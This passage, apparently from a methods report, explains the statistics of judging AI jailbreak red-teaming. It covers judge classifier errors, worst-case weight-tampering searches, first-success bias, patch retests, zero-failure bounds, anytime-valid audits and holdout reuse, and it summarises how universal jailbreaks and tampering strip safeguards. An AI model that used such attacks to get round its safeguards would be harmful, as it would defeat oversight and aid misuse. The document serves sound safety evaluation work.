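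The HarmBench classifier's error rates differed widely between two sets of responses. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared the classifier with one researcher's labels on 1,040 responses to the GCG attack. The classifier wrongly flagged 6 of the 992 harmless responses, or 0.6%, and missed 21 of the 48 harmful ones. Gao's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses in his set but missed fewer than 3% of the harmful ones. The two sets differed in their labelling rules and mix of responses. A tester therefore needs to check the judge on responses from the test itself, including those selected by a search over many tries.

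A different judge can even change which model looks safer. By human label, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference well within chance. Wan and colleagues tried eight automatic judges on the same responses. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama 3. (The gap between those last two figures was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.)

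### When a test should look for the worst case

Some tests deliberately search for the strongest attack, because an attacker who can try many settings will keep the one that works. Results from an average setting are therefore a poor measure of the danger. This argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't limit the number of tries or withdraw the model afterwards.

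Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) follow this reasoning in *TAMPERBENCH*. They study tampering, in which an attacker alters a model's weights or internal activations to remove its safeguards. For each combination of 21 open models and nine kinds of tampering, they ran 40 trials with different settings and reported the highest score. They scored the altered models with StrongREJECT, which rates how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack.

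Hossain and colleagues excluded any trial that cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, by more than 10%. Without that limit, the search can select a model that answers harmful requests but can do little else. In one case, the highest-scoring trial cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. They describe the limit as a safeguard against overfitting to the safety score.

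The same project shows how much better a defence can look when it is tested against a weak attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a mild form of tampering, with few training steps and little harmful data, then searched again for the best attack settings against the tuned defence. On Qwen3-8B, tuning cut the harmfulness score under mild tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength tampering, no version of Booster or of a second defence they tuned got the score below 0.82 on any of the three models they tried.

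The highest score from 40 trials can be compared with the highest score from another 40-trial search that has the same settings to choose from, the same judge and the same limit on how much ability the model may lose. It can't be compared with the score from one default attack, because running more trials tends to raise the highest score. For the same reason, the highest score across all nine attacks, which draws on 360 trials, can't be compared with the highest score for one attack. None of these scores estimates how often an unaltered model refuses harmful requests in ordinary use.

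StrongREJECT scores also can't be converted directly into refusal rates. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

Hossain and colleagues chose the best trial by the same score they reported, so even their deliberate worst case is subject to the winner's curse. Suppose that score were an average over 300 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.35 between prompts. If all 40 trials were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 0.04 too high. That error would hardly affect the finding that every model reached 0.74, but it could exceed the difference between two similar defences. Most of the inflation would cancel out if both defences went through the same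 search.

A search for the strongest attack can also miss the true worst case, which makes a model look safer than it is. In a separate check, Hossain and colleagues gave one of their attacks 3,000 harmful training examples instead of 64, and its best score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70, with a similar loss of general ability. Retesting the winning trial on fresh prompts would correct for luck in its score, but finding the extra 0.07 required a stronger search.

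## What can be concluded when red-teaming continues until an attack succeeds?

Red-teaming that continues until an attack succeeds shows that someone can break the system and roughly how much work it took. It doesn't give a refusal rate, because the number of tries depends on the results, which makes successes divided by tries a misleading percentage.

### The bias from stopping at the first success

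Suppose a tester sends attack prompts until one works, and each try succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. If the first success comes on try N, the natural estimate of p is 1/N. The first success comes on try k with probability p(1−p)ᵏ⁻¹, because k−1 failures have to come before it. The average estimate is therefore

E[1/N] = Σ (1/k) × p(1−p)ᵏ⁻¹ = p/(1−p) × Σ (1−p)ᵏ/k = p × ln(1/p)/(1−p)

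where the sums run over k = 1, 2, 3, ... and the last step uses the standard series Σ xᵏ/k = −ln(1−x). For p = 1%, the result is about 4.7%.

Most of the excess comes from the roughly one in ten testers who are lucky enough to succeed within ten tries. Each of them reports a success rate of 10% or more, and together they contribute 2.9 of the 4.7 points. The median tester needs 69 tries and reports 1.4%.

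Pooling many testers' tries reduces the bias, but averaging their separate estimates doesn't, because each estimate has the same bias. If 20 testers need 2,000 tries between them, the pooled estimate is 20/2,000, or 1%. That figure is still too high on average, by about a twentieth of its value, but (20−1)/(2,000−1) is unbiased.

This bias makes a system look less safe than it is. But stopping early doesn't cause it when the tester reports the share of goals for which an attack succeeded within a fixed number of tries, because more tries after a success can't change that share. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents asked to carry out harmful tasks, tried up to ten strategies per prompt and moved on as soon as one worked.

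Bayesian methods are sometimes offered as a way round the problem, but they don't make the estimate right on average for any particular system. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) appeals to the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the data and the prior (what the tester believed beforehand), not on why the tester stopped. Yet with a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, the average estimate for a system with p = 1% is 6.4%, even further from the true rate than the average of 1/N. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports that a common Bayesian measure of evidence is unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions.

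### Why real attempts don't fit the model

A campaign is one complete red-teaming effort, in which each attempt may build on the results of earlier ones. In a real campaign, the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next.

The chance that an attempt succeeds can fall as a campaign goes on. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) recorded when automated attacks first succeeded. For one attack that refines its prompts in steps, 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, and by the third step there were few new ones. One likely reason is that the attack achieves the easy goals first, leaving the hard ones. In that case, the success rate across the remaining goals drops with each step even if the chance for each goal stays the same.

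The chance that an attempt succeeds can also jump. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single technique that works across many harmful requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. The chance per attempt was presumably close to zero for most of those six hours and close to one afterwards, so 1/N does not describe it in either period.

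### Finding, patching and retesting

When red-teamers report a jailbreak, the developer usually tries to patch it and then runs the same attack again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes this routine as reproducing, mitigating and retesting. The routine is good engineering, but the retest can make a useless patch look effective.

Suppose red-teamers run 1,000 attack prompts once each, and every prompt has a 5% chance of working on any try. About 50 work, and the red-teamers list these as known jailbreaks. The developer installs a patch that does nothing and reruns the list. About 47 or 48 of the 50 now fail, so the patch seems to have fixed 95%. Rerunning each prompt several times is better but may not be enough. There is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten reruns of the same prompt will all fail. The developer would need 59 failures in a row on a prompt to rule out a 5% chance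 of success with 95% confidence.

The reproduction step can solve this if it includes enough tries. An attack that worked on eight of ten tries before the patch is very unlikely to fail ten times in a row afterwards unless something has changed. An attack that worked once in ten tries needs a much longer retest, preferably run on the unpatched system as well.

Even a patch that stops the known attack may leave a close variant working. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, measured something similar in ordinary software, where AI agents attacked and repaired programs with security flaws. After the original exploit stopped working, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%), each a period with no recorded change to the software. This rate can't be carried over to jailbreaks. The intervals aren't independent, because they came from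 continuing contests in which each side could see the other's work, and some cover half-finished repairs.

*P2Patch* (2026), also on software repair, builds this problem into its method. The method attacks each patch that passes and adds any new exploit to the list that the next patch must stop. When the loop ends without a new exploit, the researchers conclude only that none was found within the budget. They then measure security on tests that were not used to build the patch.

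Safety teams can do the same by starting a new campaign after the last patch. For GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. For GPT-5.6, the security vendor Penligent writes that AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round before launch, that OpenAI mitigated the specific ones reported, and that AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. If so, the successful retests of reported jailbreaks were little evidence that the safeguards would stop new ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra includes both reruns of old jailbreaks and new rounds of automated red-teaming.

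### What zero failures show

A test with no failures still leaves room for some. If a system fails on a share p of prompts, n independent prompts will all pass with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Zero failures in 520 independent prompts puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on the failure rate. A system that fails on 1% of prompts would produce a clean result only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high, but a system that fails on 0.1% of prompts would produce a clean result 59% of the time.

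The bound doesn't apply to a list of patched jailbreaks. For 50 of them, the formula would give 5.8%, but that figure is meaningless because the team kept changing the system until all 50 failed. Zero successes were therefore guaranteed, as they were for the filter with exact-text patches. The formula is valid only if the system was already final when the prompts were drawn. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating models with fewer samples, states the same condition.

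It also needs independent prompts. For prompts that come in families of m related wordings, Kaur uses a standard correction from survey sampling. If results within a family have correlation ρ, n prompts are equivalent to about n/(1+(m−1)ρ) independent ones. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274.

For adaptive red-teaming, Kaur argues, the independent unit is the whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. To run a second, the team has to start again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first. Putting campaigns into the formula shows how little a few failed ones establish:

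| Independent campaigns, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the chance that another such campaign succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

These bounds treat all campaigns alike, whether a beginner ran them or an expert. Kaur therefore adds a measure of how well a procedure separates safe systems from unsafe ones. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. Each unsuccessful campaign then provides

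discrimination = |log₂[(1−q₁)/(1−q₀)]| bits

of evidence that the system is safe. One bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe.

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a single failed campaign gives 3.17 bits, which cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to give as much evidence for a 0.05% failure rate over a 0.1% rate. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, five failed campaigns give only 2.92 bits. If both rates are 0.9, a failed campaign gives no evidence, because the procedure fails equally often against safe and unsafe systems. Kaur chose these values to illustrate the formula, and they don't describe any real red team.

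An attack success rate, at best, estimates q₁. To measure q₁, the team has to count how often its campaigns break a positive control, which is a system already known to be unsafe. The product with its filter switched off might serve as this control. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is safe enough. Where nobody can estimate q₀, Kaur suggests using an upper limit on it, which understates the evidence.

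### Tests that stay valid whenever the tester stops

Some statistical tests stay valid however often testers check the results and whenever they stop, but an ordinary significance test does not. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note that someone who checks the p-value after every observation is certain to get a significant result eventually, even when there is no real effect.

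The alternative works like a bet. Suppose the claim under test is that a system fails on at most 5% of prompts. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the true rate is 20%. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 = 1, so the tester can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the money then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The tester can therefore reject the claim as soon as it does, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Four failures among the first 18 prompts would be enough.

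Zhou and colleagues extend this to testers who choose what to try next based on earlier results. The claim becomes that the system performs well enough on every group of inputs above a certain size, such as 5% of the total. The tester picks a group, draws an input from it at random, and bets again. Because the claim covers every large group, the bet stays fair whichever one the tester picks. In simulations on science questions with planted faults, a tester who already knew where the fault was could prove it with 15 to 25 observations. Neither these simulations nor the other experiment, which used clinical notes, tested jailbreaks.

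Red-teaming often breaks the bet's assumptions. A red-teamer who writes a clever prompt hasn't drawn it at random from a group. Even if a system refuses 99% of prompts in every large group, a skilled person can pick out the other 1%, and the bet would wrongly show that a whole group was unsafe. The claim covers only large groups, so it doesn't cover a jailbreak that appears in one prompt in a million. The system also has to stay the same throughout a bet, so the team must start a new one after each patch.

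A system can also pass such an audit, but the tester must set a budget beforehand. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the budget runs out, because an adaptive tester might still find a fault. Passing means only that this tester's strategy didn't find one. It would show that every large group is safe only if the strategy were sure to find any fault eventually. In their simulations, systems with planted faults often passed audits that followed a fixed plan. This kind of audit also can't estimate an average refusal rate, because the tester deliberately looks for hard cases.

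These tests are not valid when a team picks the best of several filters and then bets on it using the same prompts. A bet is fair only if the tester places it before knowing the outcome, and here the team already knows that the filter did well on those prompts. Hu and Tang state that the error rate of the acceptance tests in their self-improvement loops holds only for one fixed candidate on fresh items. Choosing the best candidate first or reusing the items in later rounds voids it.

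Running a separate bet on each filter doesn't remove the winner's curse. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) also gives each candidate setting its own bet. With independent bets on 20 filters that are no better than the current one, the chance of at least one false win is up to 64%. Requiring 400 units instead of 20 would limit that chance to 5% (20 × 1/400). This correction works for filters the team designed before seeing the results, but not for ones it wrote after reading the failures.

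### Why an average doesn't bound a determined attacker

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work showing that attackers who know the defence and adapt to it can get past most existing guardrails, including ones that did well on fixed prompts.

A high refusal rate on fixed prompts can't rule out a universal jailbreak. Suppose two systems each refuse 99% of a test set, and both have scattered failures with no consistent cause. If the second system also has a universal jailbreak that isn't in the test set, an attacker who finds it can get that system to answer nearly every request. The 91.5% that OpenAI reported for Astra is an average over OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests, so it doesn't mean that a determined attacker has an 8.5% chance of success. The real chance could be much higher, or lower if the set is unusually hard.

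Averages over kinds of harm can mislead in a similar way. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies said that breaking one model took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers had put special effort into the biological category. A single refusal rate over all categories would hide that difference, as would reporting only the five-hour figure.

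OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports the defender's worst-case success rate, instead of an average, against attackers who adapt over a conversation. OpenAI warns that this rate varies more as the attacker's budget grows, because both the model and the automated grader then have to be reliable in every scenario. It calls the results directional rather than definitive.

### Measuring the effort to the first success

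A better measure for red-teaming is the effort a campaign needs to achieve its first success, which can distinguish between systems even when every campaign eventually succeeds. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so in Kaur's terms a success by that team does little to distinguish between systems. But the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

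Comparing two systems with one campaign each is still very noisy. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the times to success against two equally strong systems will differ by a factor of ten or more about 18% of the time, and by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. The same team will also get faster with practice, which is another reason to use several independent campaigns.

Unsuccessful campaigns have to stay in the data. *Helpful to a Fault* handles them with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. At each success, the share of campaigns still without one shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/r, where r is the number still running just before. A campaign that ends without a success counts until it ends and then drops out. Here is an invented example with ten campaigns:

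| Hours | What happens | Campaigns running just before | Estimated share with no success yet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | One succeeds | 10 | 90% |
| 8 | One succeeds | 9 | 80% |
| 10 | Two stop without success | 8 | 80% |
| 20 | One succeeds | 6 | 67% |
| 40 | Five stop without success | 5 | 67% |

An estimated third of campaigns would succeed within 40 hours, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. Averaging only the successful campaigns would give a time to jailbreak of ten hours and ignore the seven campaigns that ended without one.

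The method assumes that whether a campaign stops early is unrelated to how likely it was to succeed. If the two that stopped at ten hours gave up because they were getting nowhere, the remaining campaigns were the more promising ones, and the estimate of a third is too high. Setting the budget beforehand avoids this problem. *Helpful to a Fault* limited every prompt to ten strategies, so its curve simply shows the share of prompts broken after one strategy, two strategies and so on. But its 176 prompts weren't independent campaigns, because they were 44 harmful tasks in four wordings each, and the same models attacked all of them.

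Red-teaming effort can be hard to measure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the hours spent on a large red-teaming programme by dividing the query logs into blocks of time and counting the blocks in which a participant was active. The researchers chose the block length so that the estimates matched the hours participants reported in a survey. They acknowledge that participants may have overstated their hours and that heavy traffic may have come from scripts. Total computing time doesn't show how long each automated search took to find its first jailbreak. OpenAI, for example, says it spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

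An effort curve lets a developer estimate risk in a way that a refusal rate doesn't. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates attackers who give up after different lengths of time. Its inputs include the chance of success after any given amount of time, with and without safeguards, and the expected damage from each success. If a universal jailbreak becomes public during the simulation, attackers keep their progress and continue as if the safeguards weren't there.

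## Does holding back some of the prompts restore a valid estimate?

Holding back some of the prompts restores a valid estimate if those prompts influenced no choices and the claim covers only prompts of the same kind. The resulting estimate is less precise, and the held-out set becomes less useful as the team reuses it.

### One untouched set

Suppose the team has 400 harmful prompts from one source. It shuffles them, tunes on 200 and holds out the other 200. The held-out prompts don't affect which setting is chosen, so they are still a random sample from the source. The chosen setting's expected score on them is therefore its true refusal rate, however many settings the team tried. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues give the same justification for held-out sets in machine learning in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), and add that an ordinary confidence interval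 is also valid.

At a 90% refusal rate, the standard error is 1.5 points with 400 prompts and 2.1 with 200, so the 95% interval widens from about ±2.9 points to ±4.2. The chosen setting also gets slightly worse. In the earlier example, where the settings' true rates had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and their chance errors had a correlation of 0.75, the setting chosen on 400 prompts is 2.5 points better than the average setting, while the one chosen on 200 is 2.3 points better.

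Whether holding back prompts brings the figure closer to the truth depends on how similar the settings are. If all 20 settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's score on all 400 prompts is 2.8 points too high on average. Its typical error (the root mean square, which includes both bias and noise) is 2.9 points, against 2.1 for the held-out score. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.75, the bias falls to 1.4 points and the typical error to about 2.0, so the score on all 400 prompts is slightly more accurate than the held-out score, despite its bias.

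The held-out score is still the better one to publish. It is as likely to be too low as too high, and readers can work out its margin of error from the number of prompts. To correct the winning setting's tuning score, they would need to know how many settings the team tried and how often those settings disagreed. The held-out score also stays valid when engineers read failures on the tuning prompts and write rules to fix them. Writing rules this way can inflate the tuning score far more than picking from a fixed list of settings does.

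### Splitting many times

A single split leaves half the prompts out of each job, and the result depends on which prompts happened to land where. SIREN, a method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in May 2026 in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, splits the prompts repeatedly. It works as follows:

1. Finish tuning and freeze a shortlist of candidate settings. Nobody adds or rewrites a candidate after this.
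2. Take a pool of test items that played no part in tuning and divide it at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on one half and turn the scores into weights. Candidate k, with score sₖ, gets a weight proportional to exp(sₖ/τ). A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the best scorer, and a large τ spreads it out.
4. Score the candidates on the other half and take the weighted average.
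5. Repeat with new random splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.

SIREN bases its confidence interval on how much each item moved the final estimate, both directly, when it was in the scoring half, and indirectly, by shifting the weights when it was in the choosing half. It subtracts the average from each item's contribution, multiplies the result by a random draw from the standard normal distribution, and adds up the products. It repeats this 2,000 times and takes the interval from the spread of the sums. This is a form of bootstrap that doesn't rerun the tuning. SIREN doesn't use the spread between the ten results because they share items, so that spread doesn't show how much the estimate would change with a new pool.

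Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, so their results measure exam accuracy, not refusals. They tuned prompts for eleven open models with two automatic methods and four budgets, which gave 176 combinations across the two subjects. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to select it was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average, depending on the subject and tuning method. SIREN's average error ranged from −0.20 to +0.08 points.

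That comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value is the score of SIREN's own weighting rule. The experiments used τ = 1 with scores between 0 and 1, so a candidate that scores 35% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 25%. The reference value is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist. The winner beats that average partly by luck and partly because it is better, and the 1.0 to 3.1 points include both effects.

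In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare each method with a reference value that follows that method's own rule. The last column gives the number of times a method correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

| What the researcher reports | Average error | Average size of error | Correct about tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner's score on the same items | +0.22 points | 0.22 points | 165 of 176 |
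| Winner's held-out score, one split | −0.66 points | 1.28 points | 126 of 176 |
| Winner's held-out score, average of ten splits | −0.44 points | 0.56 points | 148 of 176 |
| SIREN | −0.05 points | 0.24 points | 165 of 176 |

Here the winner's score does as well as SIREN, and a single split does worst. But this comparison probably favours the winner's score, because the "fresh" data are redrawn from the same table of results, and each candidate's true quality is taken to be its average in that table. A candidate that was lucky in the table therefore counts as a good one, which hides most of the winner's curse.

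A simulation in the same paper isolates the effect better. With 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average. Its nominal 95% interval contained the true value 49% of the time, and when it missed, it was always above the true value. Intervals centred on SIREN's estimate contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

A safety team would have to adapt the method because it ships one filter rather than a weighted mixture. If the team's 20 settings have an average refusal rate of 90% and the one it chose has a true rate of 92%, SIREN with τ = 1 would report about 90.0%. A τ of 0.01 would put much more weight on the highest-scoring settings, but the interval becomes less reliable as the rule gets closer to choosing a single setting. In another simulation, choosing a single winner among nearly tied candidates cut the coverage of 95% intervals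 to 89.8%. Repeated splitting also estimates the average refusal rate of settings chosen this way, which may differ from the rate of the one that ships.

The pool also has to be new to the engineers. If they read it before writing the candidate rules, splitting it afterwards doesn't remove the bias, as in the brain-imaging example.

A researcher can measure a whole tuning routine by rerunning it from the start inside each split, a method called nested cross-validation. Zhang and colleagues did this for one model on the law questions, with 20 complete reruns. The prompts that the routine produced scored 32.4% on average, and SIREN's estimate was 32.7%, though they caution that one such comparison can't establish that the two methods agree. Reruns suit automatic tuning but not tuning by hand, because engineers remember the prompts and can't repeat their work from the start.

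### A small audit after a long tuning run

When a team tunes over many rounds, its selection score can end up far from the true performance, but a small unused set still gives an unbiased check. Hu and Tang tested this on their loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. After 19 rounds, they scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection.

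For loops with 16 selection items, the gain measured on those items was 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical error of 15.5 points. The 64-item audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. It took 128 evaluations, while the loop uses 1,280 to score candidates. Shrinking the reported gains with the statistical correction described earlier removed most of the bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points.

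An error of 5.7 points is almost as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points. Where the loops had 256 selection items, the 64-item audit was less accurate than the loop's own figure. The audit had a typical error of 6.7 points, while the loop's figure had a typical error of 4.7 and was only 1.8 points too high on average. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred audit items.

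The precision of a refusal rate also depends on the number of prompts. For a rate of 90%, the standard error is 3.8 points with 64 unrelated prompts, 2.0 with 225, and 1.0 with 900. A small audit can detect a refusal rate inflated by 15 points, but it can't distinguish a filter that refuses 92% of prompts from one that refuses 90%.

### Families of prompts on both sides of the split

A random split fails when the same prompt, in slightly different form, appears on both sides. Even exact copies are easy to miss. Hu and Tang split their items by ID number and later found 12 TREC questions whose text appeared in both the held-out set and the remaining items. Of their 144 main TREC runs, 58 had used at least one of the copies. Removing the copies barely changed the results, because they affected at most two of the 600 held-out items in any run.

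A random holdout is less reliable for jailbreak sets, because testers often build them by putting many goals into a few templates. Suppose the 400 prompts come from 40 templates with ten goals each, and the filter always blocks 36 of the templates but never blocks the other four, so its refusal rate is 90%. An engineer who tunes on a random half of the prompts will see all four templates that get through and write a rule against each. Those rules also block the same templates in the held-out half, so the held-out refusal rate is 100%. On new templates from the same writers, the filter still refuses only 90%.

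The chance that a random split puts all ten prompts of one template on the same side is about one in 500, so shuffling individual prompts leaves nearly every template on both sides and doesn't protect the estimate. The team has to assign whole families, which are groups of prompts that share a template, a goal or an original text. With 20 templates on each side, about two of the successful templates will be in the held-out half, where no rule covers them, and the score will average 90%.

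Prompts often belong to two families, one for the template and one for the goal. If each of 20 templates is combined with the same 20 goals, the team can tune on 10 templates with 10 of the goals and score on the other 10 templates with the other 10 goals. The team has to leave out the remaining 200 of the 400 prompts, because each pairs a template from one side with a goal from the other. Giving each template its own goals from the start avoids this loss.

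Splitting by family doesn't show how well the filter works on prompts from other writers. Filters often score much lower on an unseen dataset, as Fomin found by leaving out one dataset at a time. To make a claim about new sources, the team has to hold out a whole source.

Families also make a held-out score less precise than its number of prompts suggests. The team can calculate the equivalent number of unrelated prompts with the correction Kaur applies to related wordings, which divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ. Here m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. Suppose the held-out half has 200 prompts in 20 families of ten, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 200 prompts are equivalent to about 105 unrelated ones, and the standard error at a 90% refusal rate is 2.9 points instead of 2.1. With ρ =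 0.5, they are equivalent to 36, and the standard error is 5.0 points. If the result depended only on the template, as in the example with four successful templates, ρ would be 1 and the 200 prompts would be equivalent to 20.

Adding more variants of the same templates improves the estimate little. With ρ = 0.1, 2,000 prompts in 20 families give about as precise an estimate as 183 unrelated prompts, so 200 unrelated prompts would do better. Repeated responses to one prompt also form a family.

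The team can get a standard error without estimating ρ. If the families are equal in size, it can compute each family's refusal rate and divide the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of families. In the example with ρ = 0.1, the family rates would have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the standard error would be 13/√20, or about 2.9 points. Kaur warns against putting the reduced number of prompts into an exact binomial interval, which is defined only for a whole number of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a model that represents the clustering directly, such as the beta-binomial. SIREN's bootstrap would similarly need to keep each family whole within one half and use one random multiplier per family.

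### Each look at the held-out score

Suppose a team gets a lower held-out score than it hoped for, adjusts the filter, scores it again on the same held-out prompts, and publishes the better result. The team has now used the held-out set to choose the filter. With 200 prompts, two equally good versions and independent errors, the published score is 1.2 points too high on average. With 20 such versions, it is 4.0 points too high.

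Dwork and colleagues show that a held-out set can give an inflated score even if nobody uses it to pick the final model. They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every point by a coin flip, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They used half the points for training and held out the rest. They kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label was large enough in both halves and had the same sign, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training half into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both halves.

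The held-out half was used only to confirm or veto single attributes, but thousands of small confirmations together biased the estimate made on it. A filter team would make the same mistake if it tested each block rule on the held-out prompts and kept the rules that seemed to help there too.

To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst may use the training data freely. When the analyst submits a classifier, the algorithm compares its training score with its held-out score. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one point, plus random noise, the analyst gets the training score back and learns only that it was about right. If they differ by more, the analyst gets the held-out score with noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the algorithm stops answering.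 The noise keeps any single item from visibly affecting an answer, so the analyst can't tune to individual items. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, though with the four-point threshold used there, its reported accuracy could be off by up to four points.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for the public leaderboards of prediction contests. The leaderboard shows a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if it beats the participant's previous best by at least that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best, so small lucky gains don't appear. Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 0.05 a participant can see at most about 20 improvements, however many entries they submit. This limits how much they can learn about the test set.

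Both methods come with proofs that hold against any strategy the analyst might use. The proofs are of little use with a few hundred prompts. Putting numbers into the published theorems gives the size of test set that would keep 20 looks within 10 points of the truth, with 95% confidence:

| How the team gets its feedback | Prompts the theorem requires |
| --- | --- |
| All scores, for 20 settings fixed before the first look | About 335 |
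| The Ladder, with each setting chosen after seeing earlier answers | Nearly 30,000 |
| Thresholdout, with each setting chosen after seeing earlier answers | About 1.1 million |

The last figure is for a budget of one, which covers the answers only until the first filter whose training score is more than five points off. With 300 prompts, the Ladder's theorem guarantees only that its figure is within about 46 points of the true value. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of prompts the Ladder needs grows with the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many prompts. The number needed also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Several engineers who each get their own feedback and share what they learn would count as several accounts.

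These are worst-case guarantees, and both methods do better in practice. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they got good results from looser ones with 10,000 held-out items. Blum and Hardt simulated a participant who uses repeated entries to inflate a score. The ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's scores were only slightly biased. They also ran the Ladder on real entries from a Kaggle contest, and its leaderboard was very close to the ordinary one. They considered this a difficult test because the contest had shown little overfitting and the ordinary leaderboard was already accurate.

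One idea in Dwork and colleagues' paper does work with 200 prompts. They show that if the feedback so far could have taken only k different forms, the chance of being misled grows by a factor of at most k. Suppose a colleague outside the filter team keeps the held-out prompts, answers only "pass" or "not yet", and stops at the first pass. Before each look, every earlier answer must have been "not yet", so k is 1. Five looks therefore carry at most five times the risk of one.

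Allowing extra looks at the held-out prompts raises the passing mark only slightly. If the team wants to claim a true refusal rate above 90% with at most a 5% risk of error, a filter tested once on 200 unrelated prompts must refuse at least 188 of them. If the team may try up to five versions, the risk of error for each must be at most 1%, which raises the mark to 190 refusals. The higher mark makes a good filter more likely to fail. A filter with a true refusal rate of 95% would pass on a given look 58% of the time, compared with 80% under the lower mark.

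A pass supports only the claim that the rate is above 90%. The passing score, say 96%, is inflated because the team stopped when it got a good result. The method also depends on the engineers never seeing which prompts got through, since they would learn far more from a list of failures than from a single yes or no.

### A design for the team with 20 settings

Fang and colleagues recommend three steps for choosing a prompt to label texts in social research: explore, select and evaluate. The filter team from the running example can combine the precautions above by using separate prompts for each step and adding a set from a new source.

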